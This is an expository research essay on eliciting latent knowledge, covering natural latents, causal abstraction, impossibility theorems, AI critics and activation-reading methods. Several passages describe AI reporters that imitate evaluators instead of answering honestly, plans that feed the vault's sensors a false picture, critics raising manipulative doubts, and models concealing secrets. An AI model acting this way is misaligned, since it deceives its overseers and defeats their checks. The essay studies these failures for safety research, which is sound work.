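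The remedy helps the detector recognise honest plans, but it can also make the detector worse at judging determinacy. If machines take over the work of a patient's organs, the camera, the pulse monitor and the blood tests all give normal readings because the body really is working. The readings would probably also agree with one another if machines had replaced only half the organs. Nobody has tampered with anything, so this future passes the test, even though it is unclear whether the patient is healthy. The stricter detector that rejected the nanobots might have rejected these machines too.

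### Unusual but clear, usual but unclear

Even a perfect detector of this kind would find departures from the usual mechanism, and a question can still have a clear answer despite such a departure. For example, the diamond is clearly in the vault after the battle of the nanobots, and the original diamond is clearly gone after a swap for a perfect replica.

A question can also become unclear even when every step happens in the usual way. Suppose a grower asks an AI for larger and sweeter strawberries, and it breeds them for ten thousand generations by crossing plants and sowing the seeds. Every fruit descends from a plant people would recognise as a strawberry. But the last ones may have as much in common with a melon as with a strawberry, and it may be unclear what to call them. The test that rejected the assembled strawberry would pass them, because it checks each step and no single step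 is unusual.

A detector can therefore safely judge whether a question still has a clear answer only if the way the predictor arrives at its forecast changes whenever the question becomes unclear. For the patient with machines for organs, this could hold if the predictor works out the patient's movements from the behaviour of individual tissues. It would not hold if the predictor records only that the heart is pumping normally, since a mechanical heart does that too.

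## When a concept must carry over between two world models

If people could prove that "healthy" has a counterpart among the predictor's variables in some futures but not in others, they could keep to the futures where it has one without finding the counterpart. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a result of roughly this kind in *Natural Latents*. They give conditions under which one agent's concept must be a function of another agent's variables, even if nobody knows what those variables are.

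### Two conditions on a variable

A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model that no sensor measures directly, such as the bias of a coin, which people can only infer from flips. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents who use different latent variables but make the same predictions about some observations. The agents split the observations into two parts, *X₁* and *X₂*, such as the footage from two cameras. A latent variable Λ may then meet either or both of two conditions:

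- *Mediation:* the parts are independent once Λ is known, so P(*X₁*, *X₂* | Λ) = P(*X₁* | Λ) × P(*X₂* | Λ).
- *Redundancy:* each part is enough to recover Λ, so Λ = *f₁*(*X₁*) = *f₂*(*X₂*) for some functions *f₁* and *f₂*.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. For example, two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, which a physicist could estimate from either. Once she knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in the other.

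Let Λ′ be a person's concept and Λ the predictor's latent variable, which could be its whole internal state. If Λ′ is redundant and Λ mediates, then Λ determines Λ′. The exact case has a short proof. Given Λ, *X₁* and *X₂* are independent, and so are *f₁*(*X₁*) and *f₂*(*X₂*). But these two are always equal, because both equal Λ′. Independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

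The two agents must make the same predictions because otherwise the cameras might always match in the person's model but not in the predictor's. Redundancy is also necessary if the guarantee must hold whatever variables the predictor uses. The predictor might use *X₁* as its latent variable, since *X₁* trivially mediates, or it might use *X₂*. A concept that is a function of every possible choice must therefore be recoverable from each part alone.

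A weaker form of redundancy requires only that people can recover the variable after dropping any one part. In 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, any 999 give nearly the same estimate of the bias, though a single roll gives a very poor one. With only two parts, the weak and strong forms are the same. The error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the rolls as two batches of 500.

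### A coin flipped 1,000 times

Few concepts meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form. Let *H*(*A* | *B*) be the average uncertainty about *A*, in bits, that remains after learning *B*. If Λ fails mediation by at most *ε*ₘ bits and *H*(Λ′ | *Xᵢ*) is at most *ε*ᵣ bits for each part, then

*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ *ε*ₘ + 2*ε*ᵣ.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias, its chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the predictor stores the exact bias, while a person only has a concept for whether the first batch was mostly heads.

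The flips are independent given the bias, so *ε*ₘ = 0. The first batch determines the answer to the person's question. The second nearly always gives the same answer but leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two batches' errors separately tightens the bound to 0.058 bits.

This average hides a large difference between coins. The following approximate figures ignore exact ties.

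| Bias of the coin | Chance of mostly heads | Uncertainty left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.51 | 74% | 0.83 |
| 0.53 | 97% | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

The translation works almost perfectly for most coins and fails completely for a fair one. Similarly, if a patient's health is entirely unsettled in one future in a million, that future adds only a millionth of a bit to the average, but a planner might still select it.

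### Looser conditions and larger sets of concepts

Researchers have extended the theory to variables that people can't recover so precisely. A looser version of redundancy requires only that, once people know one part of the observations, the other adds almost no information about the variable. Lorell's *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) proves that whenever some variable nearly meets the looser conditions, another variable nearly meets the strict ones. The proof was found with the help of AI and checked by computer. The total error grows by at most a constant factor, which Lorell first bounded at 1,771. Others soon reduced that bound to 96 and showed that the factor can't be below about 1.95.

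With a factor of 96, an error of 0.001 bits under the looser conditions becomes at most 0.096 bits under the strict ones. But an error of just over 0.01 bits could become a whole bit, the most uncertainty a yes-or-no question can have. The second variable is also a function of the observations, so it may not be quite the concept people started with.

Another extension covers many related concepts at once. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* describes a theory by Sam Eisenstat in which each latent variable belongs to a subset of the observations. For instance, points on a map might form four clusters, arranged in two pairs. One variable gives the centre of a cluster, another the centre of a pair, and a third the shape that all four clusters share. If two models organise their variables perfectly by Eisenstat's standard, each concept in one is determined by its counterpart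 in the other together with the broader concepts above it. This may suit a concept with many parts, such as "healthy", better than a single variable does. However, a perfect arrangement requires each observation to reveal every variable that contributes to it, so the theory still depends on redundancy.

### When two readings stop agreeing

*Natural Latents* is about whether concepts can be translated. It doesn't address whether questions have clear answers, but a failure of redundancy might indicate that a concept has stopped applying. The following test is an extrapolation from the theory.

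Suppose the owner of the two stones keeps a record of where each stone has been and can scan a stone for a chemical fingerprint that depends on its atoms. In familiar cases, the record and the scan always agree on whether the stone on the pedestal is the original, so either one is enough to tell whether it is the "same diamond". If machines exchange the atoms of the two stones, the record and the scan will disagree. A judge could therefore reject any future in which the predictor forecasts such a disagreement. This applies the idea of agreement among candidate translators and limits each candidate to one part of the evidence.

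The judge wouldn't have to interpret the predictor's internal variables. It also wouldn't need labels from unfamiliar futures, because people could learn to read the record and the scan in familiar ones. If machines exchange the atoms in 1% of futures, and the stone is equally likely to be either one, the uncertainty left about one reading after seeing the other rises from 0 to about 0.08 bits.

The main difficulty is choosing the right parts. The test works because the record tracks a stone's history and the scan tracks its matter, which correspond to the two meanings of "same diamond". Two copies of the record would have matched whatever happened to the atoms. People who have never considered that the atoms could be exchanged may have no reason to buy a scanner.

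Calculating the errors exactly is feasible only for very simple observations. In the coin example, each batch reduces to a count of heads, so a short program can check all of the roughly one million pairs of counts. A black-and-white image of 100 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible values, so a judge would have to sample the predictor's forecasts instead. If a plan leads to conflicting readings in 1 of every 1,000 possible outcomes, the judge needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a conflict.

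Mediation is harder to check than agreement, because people have to show that nothing else connects the two parts. In an example from the earlier account that *Natural Latents* developed from, the exact share of sixes in 1,000 rolls of a die fails this test, even though it looks like a good summary of the die's bias. Someone who knows the exact share and 999 of the rolls can work out whether the last roll was a six, so the rolls are not independent given the share. The bias passes only because it is slightly uncertain. A variable can therefore fail because of its last few decimal places, even when it seems to express the right concept.

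### Every camera showing the same false picture

The test does badly on the SmartVault, where the danger is a false picture that looks right. The table shows what two cameras would display in four futures.

| Future | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Readings agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | Empty pedestal | Yes |
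| A thief hacks one camera | Diamond | Empty pedestal | No |
| A thief hacks both cameras | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |

The test catches a thief who hacks one camera but not one who hacks both. Adding more cameras does not help if the thief sends them all the same picture, because the observations become more redundant, which seems to confirm that there is a diamond.

Suppose the diamond stays in 50% of futures, a thief takes it openly in 40%, and a thief takes it after hacking both cameras in 10%. The variable "the screens show a diamond" is perfectly redundant, because either camera reveals it. The variable "the diamond is in the vault" is not, because looking at a camera still leaves an average uncertainty of 0.39 bits about it. But people could calculate that figure only if they knew what happened in the hacked futures. In familiar cases the two variables are always equal, so people using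 the theory would certify the one about the screens while believing they were checking the one about the diamond.

In the proof, *f₁*(*X₁*) has a single value for each value of Λ, so one can compute the translation by generating a camera picture from the predictor's state and then reading the picture as a person would. This is what a human simulator does. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation only for concepts that people could already read off the observations, and for those the human simulator gives the right answer. A reader commenting on *Natural Latents* made the related point that people often care about things that typical sensors come nowhere near determining.

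One could instead let the observations include everything a person might see by entering the vault, cutting the diamond in half or testing its atoms. A false picture would then have to match the results of every possible inspection. But the person and the predictor would need to make the same predictions about all those inspections, and in strange futures they probably would not. Wentworth has acknowledged that the theorems are not always robust when the two agents agree only approximately, although a version based on an idealised theory of prediction is robust in that case. The predictor may also have no forecast for inspections that nobody trained it to predict.

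### Any network, any algorithm

Researchers can also look for a translation inside the predictor. They propose a simple model with variables people understand, then test whether changing the predictor's internal state has the effects the simple model implies. Geiger and colleagues (2025) developed the theory behind this test, *causal abstraction*, as a common framework for many methods of interpreting neural networks.

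For the SmartVault, the simple model might have a variable for whether there is a diamond. Researchers would look for an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the predictor's internal state in new coordinates, one of which is meant to stand for the diamond. They would then copy the diamond coordinate from a future without a diamond into a future with one, and convert the result back into an internal state. If the map is right, the predictor should now forecast an empty pedestal in an otherwise unchanged scene. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that give the expected result.

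This seems much more demanding than finding a correlation, but if the map can take any form, the test can always succeed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that one can match any algorithm to any neural network under five conditions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
2. Different inputs always produce different internal states, at every layer.
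3. At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

The result covers swaps that use values arising from actual inputs. An internal state identifies the input that produced it, so a sufficiently complex map can look up the input, calculate the algorithm's variable and write it into a coordinate. After a swap, the map can convert the new combination of coordinates into whatever internal state leads to the expected output, so the map carries out the algorithm and the network need not compute any part of it.

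Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences in which two people meet and one gives something to the other. The algorithm for this task had a single internal variable, the order of the names. They tested language models of four sizes, and only the two larger ones had learned the task. When the models' weights were still random, complex maps achieved 100% accuracy at every size. Complex maps could also match the algorithm to the two smaller models after training, though less accurately. The theorem does not cover these results, because the models did not meet the fifth condition. On a simpler task, which was to compare pairs of inputs, the maps reached over 80% accuracy with a small random network.

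A random network has learned nothing about who gives what to whom, so if this knowledge appears when a map is applied to the network, it must have come from the map. If people used the same method on a predictor, finding a map for "healthy" would not show that the predictor represented health. A judge that rejected a future only when no map worked would never reject anything, because some map would always work.

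*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relates the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. They pointed out that a claim that something performs a given computation becomes trivial if the rules for matching physical states to computational steps are loose enough. The theorem shows that requiring the right causes and effects does not solve this problem if the mapping is unrestricted, though many people had assumed it would.

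The maps can fail on new cases, and people can test for this. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low on the new names. A map that had found something real in the network should have worked for both. Testing on new cases is therefore a useful precaution, but for the vault, people can score those tests only in cases they understand.

### Simple maps that join unrelated variables

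An obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, which rotate and stretch the coordinates. In the sentence task, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the largest model had finished training, so they seemed to reflect what the model had learned. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that linear maps can also mislead.

They imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" after "key" and "are" after "keys". Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but connects it to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction in the model's internal space that controls the verb. Copying the combined coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", which makes the model appear to choose the verb by gender even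 though gender has no effect on its choice.

Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a *parasite feature*. They proved that a linear map can create a parasite feature whenever one direction cleanly separates two groups of inputs, another direction controls the output, and the inputs within each group are similar enough that swaps between them don't change the output by accident. They then created the gender feature in an ordinary language model without adding a neuron.

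Sutter and colleagues found a more plausible-looking example in how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether to carry a one. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry and gives 91. If someone copies in the variable's value from 18 + 11, which requires no carry, the answer should become 81. Using a linear map, they found a coordinate that reliably produced such changes. But when they deleted the two dimensions the map had used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model did not use the feature to add, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

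The same could happen in the SmartVault. Suppose that in familiar cases the alarm is silent whenever the diamond is safe and rings whenever it is gone. A linear map could combine a direction that tracks the alarm with one that controls whether the forecast shows a diamond. The combined coordinate would pass the swap tests, but it would give the wrong answer if a thief silenced the alarm. *Small Foundational Puzzle for Causal Theories of Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a simpler case. If people test a network only on the input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), the second input can be the cause of the output in a valid abstraction even though the real cause is the first. The mistake appears only on a new pair such as (0, 1).

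Researchers may be able to rule out some of these mistakes by also requiring that a map is simple, works on new cases and uses variables the predictor needs. The last requirement calls for separate evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a method can identify a feature uniquely without showing that the model computes with it. But a variable for "the screens show a diamond" could still meet all three requirements, because the predictor's task is to forecast what the screens show.

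A perfect map also would not settle whether a question is determinate. In the example of the two stones, the concepts of the same history and the same atoms might both carry over exactly, but people would still have to recognise that "the same diamond" could mean either.

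## Asking the model whether the question still has a clear answer

A reporter already answers questions about predicted futures, so people could also ask it, "Would a person who understood this future find it unclear whether the patient is healthy?" This is a *second-order question* because it is about another question. If the answer is "yes", the planner looks for another plan. Asking it seems to spare people the search for admissible translations and for variables that could make it unclear whether a concept applies, but nobody can tell whether training has made the reporter a direct translator or a human simulator.

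### What a human simulator would answer

A human simulator uses only the footage and the plan. It answers the second-order question by predicting whether a person watching the footage would expect a fully informed person to hesitate.

Suppose tiny machines have taken over a patient's organs and nerves, cell by cell. On camera, the patient eats breakfast and jokes with a nurse. Anyone who knew about the machines would hesitate over whether the word "healthy" applies, but the viewer has no reason to doubt it, so the human simulator answers that the question has a clear answer.

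Now suppose a patient has recovered from an ordinary infection in a hospital that covers everyone in a reflective film to keep germs out. On camera, the patient is a faceless shape that seems to dissolve whenever it moves. A viewer might doubt that "healthy" means anything for such a shape, so the human simulator answers that the question is unclear. Someone who knew about the film would see that the patient is healthy.

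| Predicted future | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Machines run the organs, and the patient looks ordinary | Clear | Unclear |
| The patient has recovered, and the film looks bizarre | Unclear | Clear |

The mistake about the film makes the planner reject a good plan, but the mistake about the machines is worse because it allows the kind of future that the second-order question was supposed to exclude.

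The phrase "a person who understood this future" doesn't prevent the mistake, since a human simulator can only give the viewer's guess about what such a person would think. More labels of the same kind wouldn't prevent it either, even if they included familiar borderline cases, such as whether a man who is 1.8 metres tall is tall, to teach the reporter when to answer "unclear". People recognise those cases from what they can see, so both reporters would match those labels too.

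### What happened, and what people would call it

Answering the second-order question requires knowing what will happen and how people would use the word "healthy" if they were told about it. People can provide plenty of training data about their use of words without any predictor. For example, they can read a description of a patient whose organs are all machines and answer "healthy", "not healthy" or "unclear". Philosophers have also written a lot about such cases. Christiano and colleagues use a similar standard, counting a model as understanding a question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that might clarify the terms.

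The harder part is getting a true description of the future. A human simulator would describe a patient eating breakfast, and people would correctly reply that such a patient sounds healthy. The second-order question therefore replaces the problem of translating "healthy" with that of translating words like "machine" and "organ". Those words may be easier to translate, which would be progress, but people would still need a translation they can trust.

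The predictor may also never have computed whether the question is clear. Tracking a theft improves a predictor's forecasts, but whether "healthy" still applies doesn't change the patient's pulse or the camera image. It affects what people would say if they learned about the machines, and a predictor of hospital footage might never have to forecast that. A reporter could then meet ARC's standard for ELK and still get the second-order question wrong.

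The predictor may not even represent the facts about the machines. Several alignment researchers have described a plan that permanently feeds all the vault's sensors a simulation of an undisturbed room. Once a predictor has inferred this, it can forecast the readings without tracking the real diamond. It could save computation by reusing its variable for the real diamond to track the simulated one. A direct translator that read this variable would answer that the diamond was in the vault, regardless of where the real diamond was.

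The owner could catch this plan by asking whether anyone had tampered with the sensors, because the predictor has to register the tampering before it can take the shortcut. But another plan might build a smarter AI that keeps the readings normal by methods the predictor can't foresee. The predictor might then have no variable for tampering, and the owner would need to ask whether the plan builds such an AI. The researchers found a question that would expose each plan, but no reason to think any list of questions would be complete. "Is it still clear whether the patient is healthy?" is a very general question of this kind. If the predictor has stopped tracking the patient's body, a reporter has nothing to base an answer on.

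### What the impossibility theorem proves

In their 2026 paper on eliciting latent knowledge, Friedl and colleagues model training with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. It has special nodes for an AI's decisions and for the score that training maximises. In their main example, an AI receives a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects all three measurements, but the developers have no direct record of it. Training therefore cannot directly reward the AI for being right about whether it was sunny, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

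They define an answer as *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy will sometimes be honest but wrong. For a sufficiently capable AI that observes enough to determine the answer, the two notions coincide, so rewarding true answers might seem to be a good way to get honest ones. The difficulty is that rewards come from an evaluator, who can only compare the AI's answer with the evaluator's own best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this:

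- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that achieves the best possible score gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions, training may still produce an AI that gives the evaluator's answers.

To illustrate the first result, suppose people label 1,000 futures and wrongly mark 20 as clear because the patients with machines for organs looked ordinary. A reporter that predicts people's labels can match all 1,000, while an honest one matches 980. If the 20 mistakes were random, no reporter could predict them, so none could be expected to match more labels than the honest one.

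The second result is a more precise version of the argument that correct labels can't separate a direct translator from a human simulator. Throughout training, an AI gets the same score whether it is graded on giving the most probable true answer or on matching the evaluator. A training method that doesn't favor any one of the AIs that perform equally well may therefore produce one that shares the evaluator's mistakes in other conditions.

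The theorem shows only that this may happen, not how likely it is. It also doesn't apply to a training method that favours honest AIs for some reason other than their behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internals, to provide feedback.

Some of their assumptions are generous, namely that the AI and the developers share the same variables, that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables, and that the AI is never mistaken about what it observes. The first result also requires that the AI's answers affect nothing except its score. This requirement is reasonable for a reporter that labels recorded footage, but not for one whose answers determine which plan the SmartVault carries out.

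No question can be indeterminate in this model, because every variable has exactly one value in every state. An honest AI always reports a value, even if it considers several almost equally likely. Asking for probabilities would not fix this, because an AI that gives "healthy" a probability of 50% might be unsure whether the patient has an infection, or it might be certain about the machines and have no better way to express that the word no longer fits.

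One could represent the second-order question by adding a variable with the values "clear" and "unclear", and the proof would then apply unchanged. People correctly judge whether "healthy" applies in familiar cases but misjudge the patient with machines for organs, so training on their feedback may produce a simulator of their judgements about clarity. However, adding the variable assumes that the AI already represents whether a human word applies, and that "clear" has no borderline cases. Friedl and colleagues leave open what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the AI's model. Their result is therefore good evidence that feedback can't guarantee correct answers to the second-order question, even under favourable assumptions. It doesn't rule out a judge designed to reject everything unfamiliar, because such a judge doesn't depend on how training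 generalises.

### One bit and a rough description

The length of an answer is a poor guide to how much someone must know to give it, so the fact that the second-order question has a one-bit answer is little reason to expect it to be easier. "Is the diamond in the vault?" also has a one-bit answer, and a human simulator can get it wrong.

A better reason is that people may need only a rough description of a future to see that the question is unclear. If they learn that machines do the work of a patient's organs, they can doubt whether "healthy" still applies without knowing how the machines work or whether any are faulty. They would probably need to know much more to decide whether the patient was healthy.

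But a rough description can only establish that there is a doubt, for which a single fact can be enough. To conclude that the question is clear, people need some assurance that the description leaves out nothing that would change their minds. For example, "The patient is eating breakfast in a hospital bed" is true of an ordinary recovery, but also of a patient whose organs have been replaced by machines. This is a problem because the planner needs futures for which the answer is "clear".

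### Critics that raise doubts

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues proposed training an AI critic to point out ways a person's judgement might be wrong. They wanted to prevent mistakes in the labels used to train a reporter, but a critic could also look for reasons to doubt that a concept applies. If the critic told people about the machines, they could withhold judgement about the patient.

They thought that this would be relatively easy for an AI that can predict events, the truth and people's judgements, because it would have a good idea of where people go wrong. It would not matter if people were often unsure, as long as they were confident about a reasonable number of cases. If a reporter needed a billion labels without a single error, those confident judgements could be wrong no more than about once in a billion cases.

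A critic's objections can be useful even if nobody trusts the critic. If it claims that a patient's heart is mechanical, people may be able to check, and if they can't, they can reject the plan without losing much. But the critic's silence is evidence that the question is clear only if the critic would have objected to an unclear one.

Suppose a planner considers a million plans and 1% lead to unclear futures. A good critic objects to 99% of the unclear futures and 10% of the clear ones, which leaves 100 unclear futures and 891,000 clear ones without an objection. About 1 in 9,000 of these remaining futures is unclear, compared with 1 in 100 at the start. Suppose instead that the critic only raises doubts that would occur to someone watching the footage, and objects to 10% of futures whether or not they are clear. Then 1 in 100 of the remaining futures is still unclear. The two critics might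 behave identically in familiar cases, so people would not know which one they had.

Another problem is that a critic rewarded for changing people's minds may learn to raise persuasive doubts instead of justified ones. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say that a sufficiently sophisticated AI may be able to make a person uncertain about anything. They hoped to prevent this with methods such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other before a human judge, but did not work out the details.

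Besides reducing coverage, a critic that can make people doubt any plan could control the outcome. It could object to every plan except one, and people following the seemingly safe policy of rejecting whatever seems doubtful would be left with that plan. If that plan is bad, a second critic might expose it, but people would again depend on a critic to report the problem.

### When a source can help to vouch for itself

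People might try to check a reporter by asking it how reliable it is. The philosopher William Alston called an argument *epistemically circular* if it aims to show that a source is reliable but people can justify its premises only by relying on that source. For example, someone could argue that their eyesight is good because often, when they seemed to see a cup, there was one. But they know the cups were there only from looking. The argument isn't logically circular, because its conclusion is not one of its premises.

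Alston thought that such an argument could justify trust in a source if the source was in fact reliable. But it can't resolve a serious doubt about the source, because a fortune-teller could defend a crystal ball the same way, by consulting it. The SmartVault's owner has such a doubt. A direct translator would correctly answer "yes" if asked whether its judgements about clarity were right, but a human simulator would also answer "yes", because a person watching the footage would agree with its judgements.

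A source can help show that it is trustworthy by passing a check it could have failed. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a reporter is a direct translator and a 90% chance that it is a human simulator. Both would endorse themselves, so an endorsement leaves the chance that it is a direct translator at 10%. Suppose the owner then runs ten independent tests that a direct translator always passes and a human simulator passes half the time. A direct translator is 1,024 times as likely as a human simulator to pass all ten, so if the reporter does, the chance that it is a direct translator rises from 10% to about 99%.

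Such tests are hard to find. One option is to check whether a reporter's answers about different futures are consistent with each other. ARC suspects that a bad reporter could always appear consistent, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. But ARC did not rule out that appearing consistent might take more computation than answering honestly.

Another option is for one person to set up a case that others will misunderstand. Someone could secretly replace the parts of a chair one at a time, film the chair before and after, and label the question "Is this the same chair?" as unclear. A viewer would see an ordinary chair, so a reporter that imitated viewers would fail the test. This check doesn't rely on the reporter, because the label comes from the person who replaced the parts.

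Christiano and colleagues considered a similar proposal for ordinary questions about the SmartVault. They objected that the reporter could imitate a viewer who considers every trick a person might think of. If people know a hundred ways to tamper with a camera, this reporter would check for all of them but still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands. Staged cases can therefore provide evidence that a reporter recognises the kinds of unclear future that people have thought of, but not that it recognises others.

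### Answering questions that have no answer

Tests of current language models give some evidence about whether an AI will volunteer that a question has no clear answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that nobody could properly answer. One is about how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but it leaves out the dog's weight. Others have false premises, depend on personal opinion, or leave it unclear what the person wants to know. A response counted as abstaining if it avoided a definite answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and it was right in 88% of the cases that people checked.

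How often models abstained on unanswerable questions ranged from nearly always, on a set about things nobody knows, to almost never, on a set of medical questions. Making models larger had almost no effect, but carefully written instructions helped. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their written reasoning. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy on questions with answers but generally made them worse at abstaining.

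*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but the models don't abstain accordingly. This is encouraging for a determinacy judge because the information can be present even if the answer doesn't reveal it. But the researchers could find that information because they knew which problems were unsolvable, and people don't know which questions about an unfamiliar future lack a clear answer.

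*AbstentionBench* tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are old by the standards of late 2026, so its scores are not a good guide to what current models can do. Its questions also differ from the second-order question, however well a model scores. A reader can see the defect in the question itself, such as the dog's missing weight. In many of the questions, the answer is also unknown rather than indeterminate, since weighing the dog would settle the dose. A human simulator could get a perfect score and still say that the question has a clear answer for the patient with machines for organs.

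### Putting activations into words

Some newer methods come much closer to being reporters because they describe a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, in ordinary language. Unlike the detectors that flag an unusual mechanism, they can give a reason for doubt that people can evaluate, such as "the heart is a machine".

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The roughly one million training examples were questions about the hidden instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. They then tested these oracles on models that had learned to conceal something.

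In one test, the model gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. In another, the model secretly followed a coded instruction, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. These results are impressive because the oracle wasn't trained on activations from such models, but an owner who relied on it would get the secret word wrong about four times out of five.

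An oracle may also reach a correct answer in the wrong way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle might reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that text alone. A human simulator does much the same when it recovers the footage and answers from that. On any question the text settles, such an oracle would be indistinguishable from one that reads what the model has concluded. The tests with secrets are valuable because the secret is not in the text.

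Oracles, like critics, can fail to mention something important. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model's activations represent a concept and whether an oracle can put it into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle with a blind spot for "artificial organ" might describe everything else in the hospital correctly and never mention the machines.

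Natural language autoencoders don't need labelled answers for their main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic train one language model to turn an activation into a description and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original. This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, though the researchers start with models that have learned to summarise text and penalise them for drifting too far from that starting point.

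The descriptions are often informative. When an early version of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English, the descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated replies. The discovery is good evidence that the descriptions were informative, because people could inspect the data without relying on them.

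The researchers could also change what the model wrote by editing a description. At the end of a line of verse, the description mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time.

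However, the descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about a historical dynasty, one might name a king whom the text never mentions. False details usually fit the general theme, and claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true. People can catch such mistakes by reading the text, but they can't check claims about what a model believes this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for whether Claude suspects it is being tested, so they checked indirectly, by confirming that the descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often when they made the tests more realistic.

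The reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, but a rare and important fact can easily be in the rest. Suppose the sign that "healthy" has stopped applying appears in 1 in 1,000 activations and accounts for a tenth of the typical variation when it does. Leaving it out of every description would reduce the captured share by only about 0.01 percentage points. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives a related warning that an interpretability label that performs well may fail when the data change.

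Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested more directly whether the descriptions reveal things a model can't or won't report, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge the native language of essay writers, the period of old books and the age of bloggers. With almost every wording of the questions, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions brought out information that the model had but could not use when asked directly.

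They also reduced invented claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the claims that people could check against the text considerably more accurate. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A critic or a determinacy judge might respond to penalties in the same way, by learning to avoid saying anything definite.

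With more training on reconstruction, all the scores improved at first, but the descriptions later became less informative about the period of books and the methods used in mathematics problems, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may replace details useful to people with others that help reconstruct the activation. In the extreme case, a description could allow good reconstruction by repeating the original text word for word.

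One of their tests is especially relevant to the second-order question. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it chose a wrong answer, they removed the misleading mark to see whether the answer changed, then checked whether a description of the activations revealed the mark's influence. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their modifications to the method helped much. They think activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. The second-order question is also about other circumstances, namely what people would think if they understood a future that they don't. A predictor may have no more need to compute that in advance.

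### Concepts learned from human text

These experiments are close to the best case for translation. The models' concepts come largely from human writing, so if a language model represents that a patient has a mechanical heart, it probably learned about mechanical hearts from people's written descriptions. The oracle or autoencoder usually starts as a copy of the same model, so it already has the words for these concepts and much of the same internal structure.

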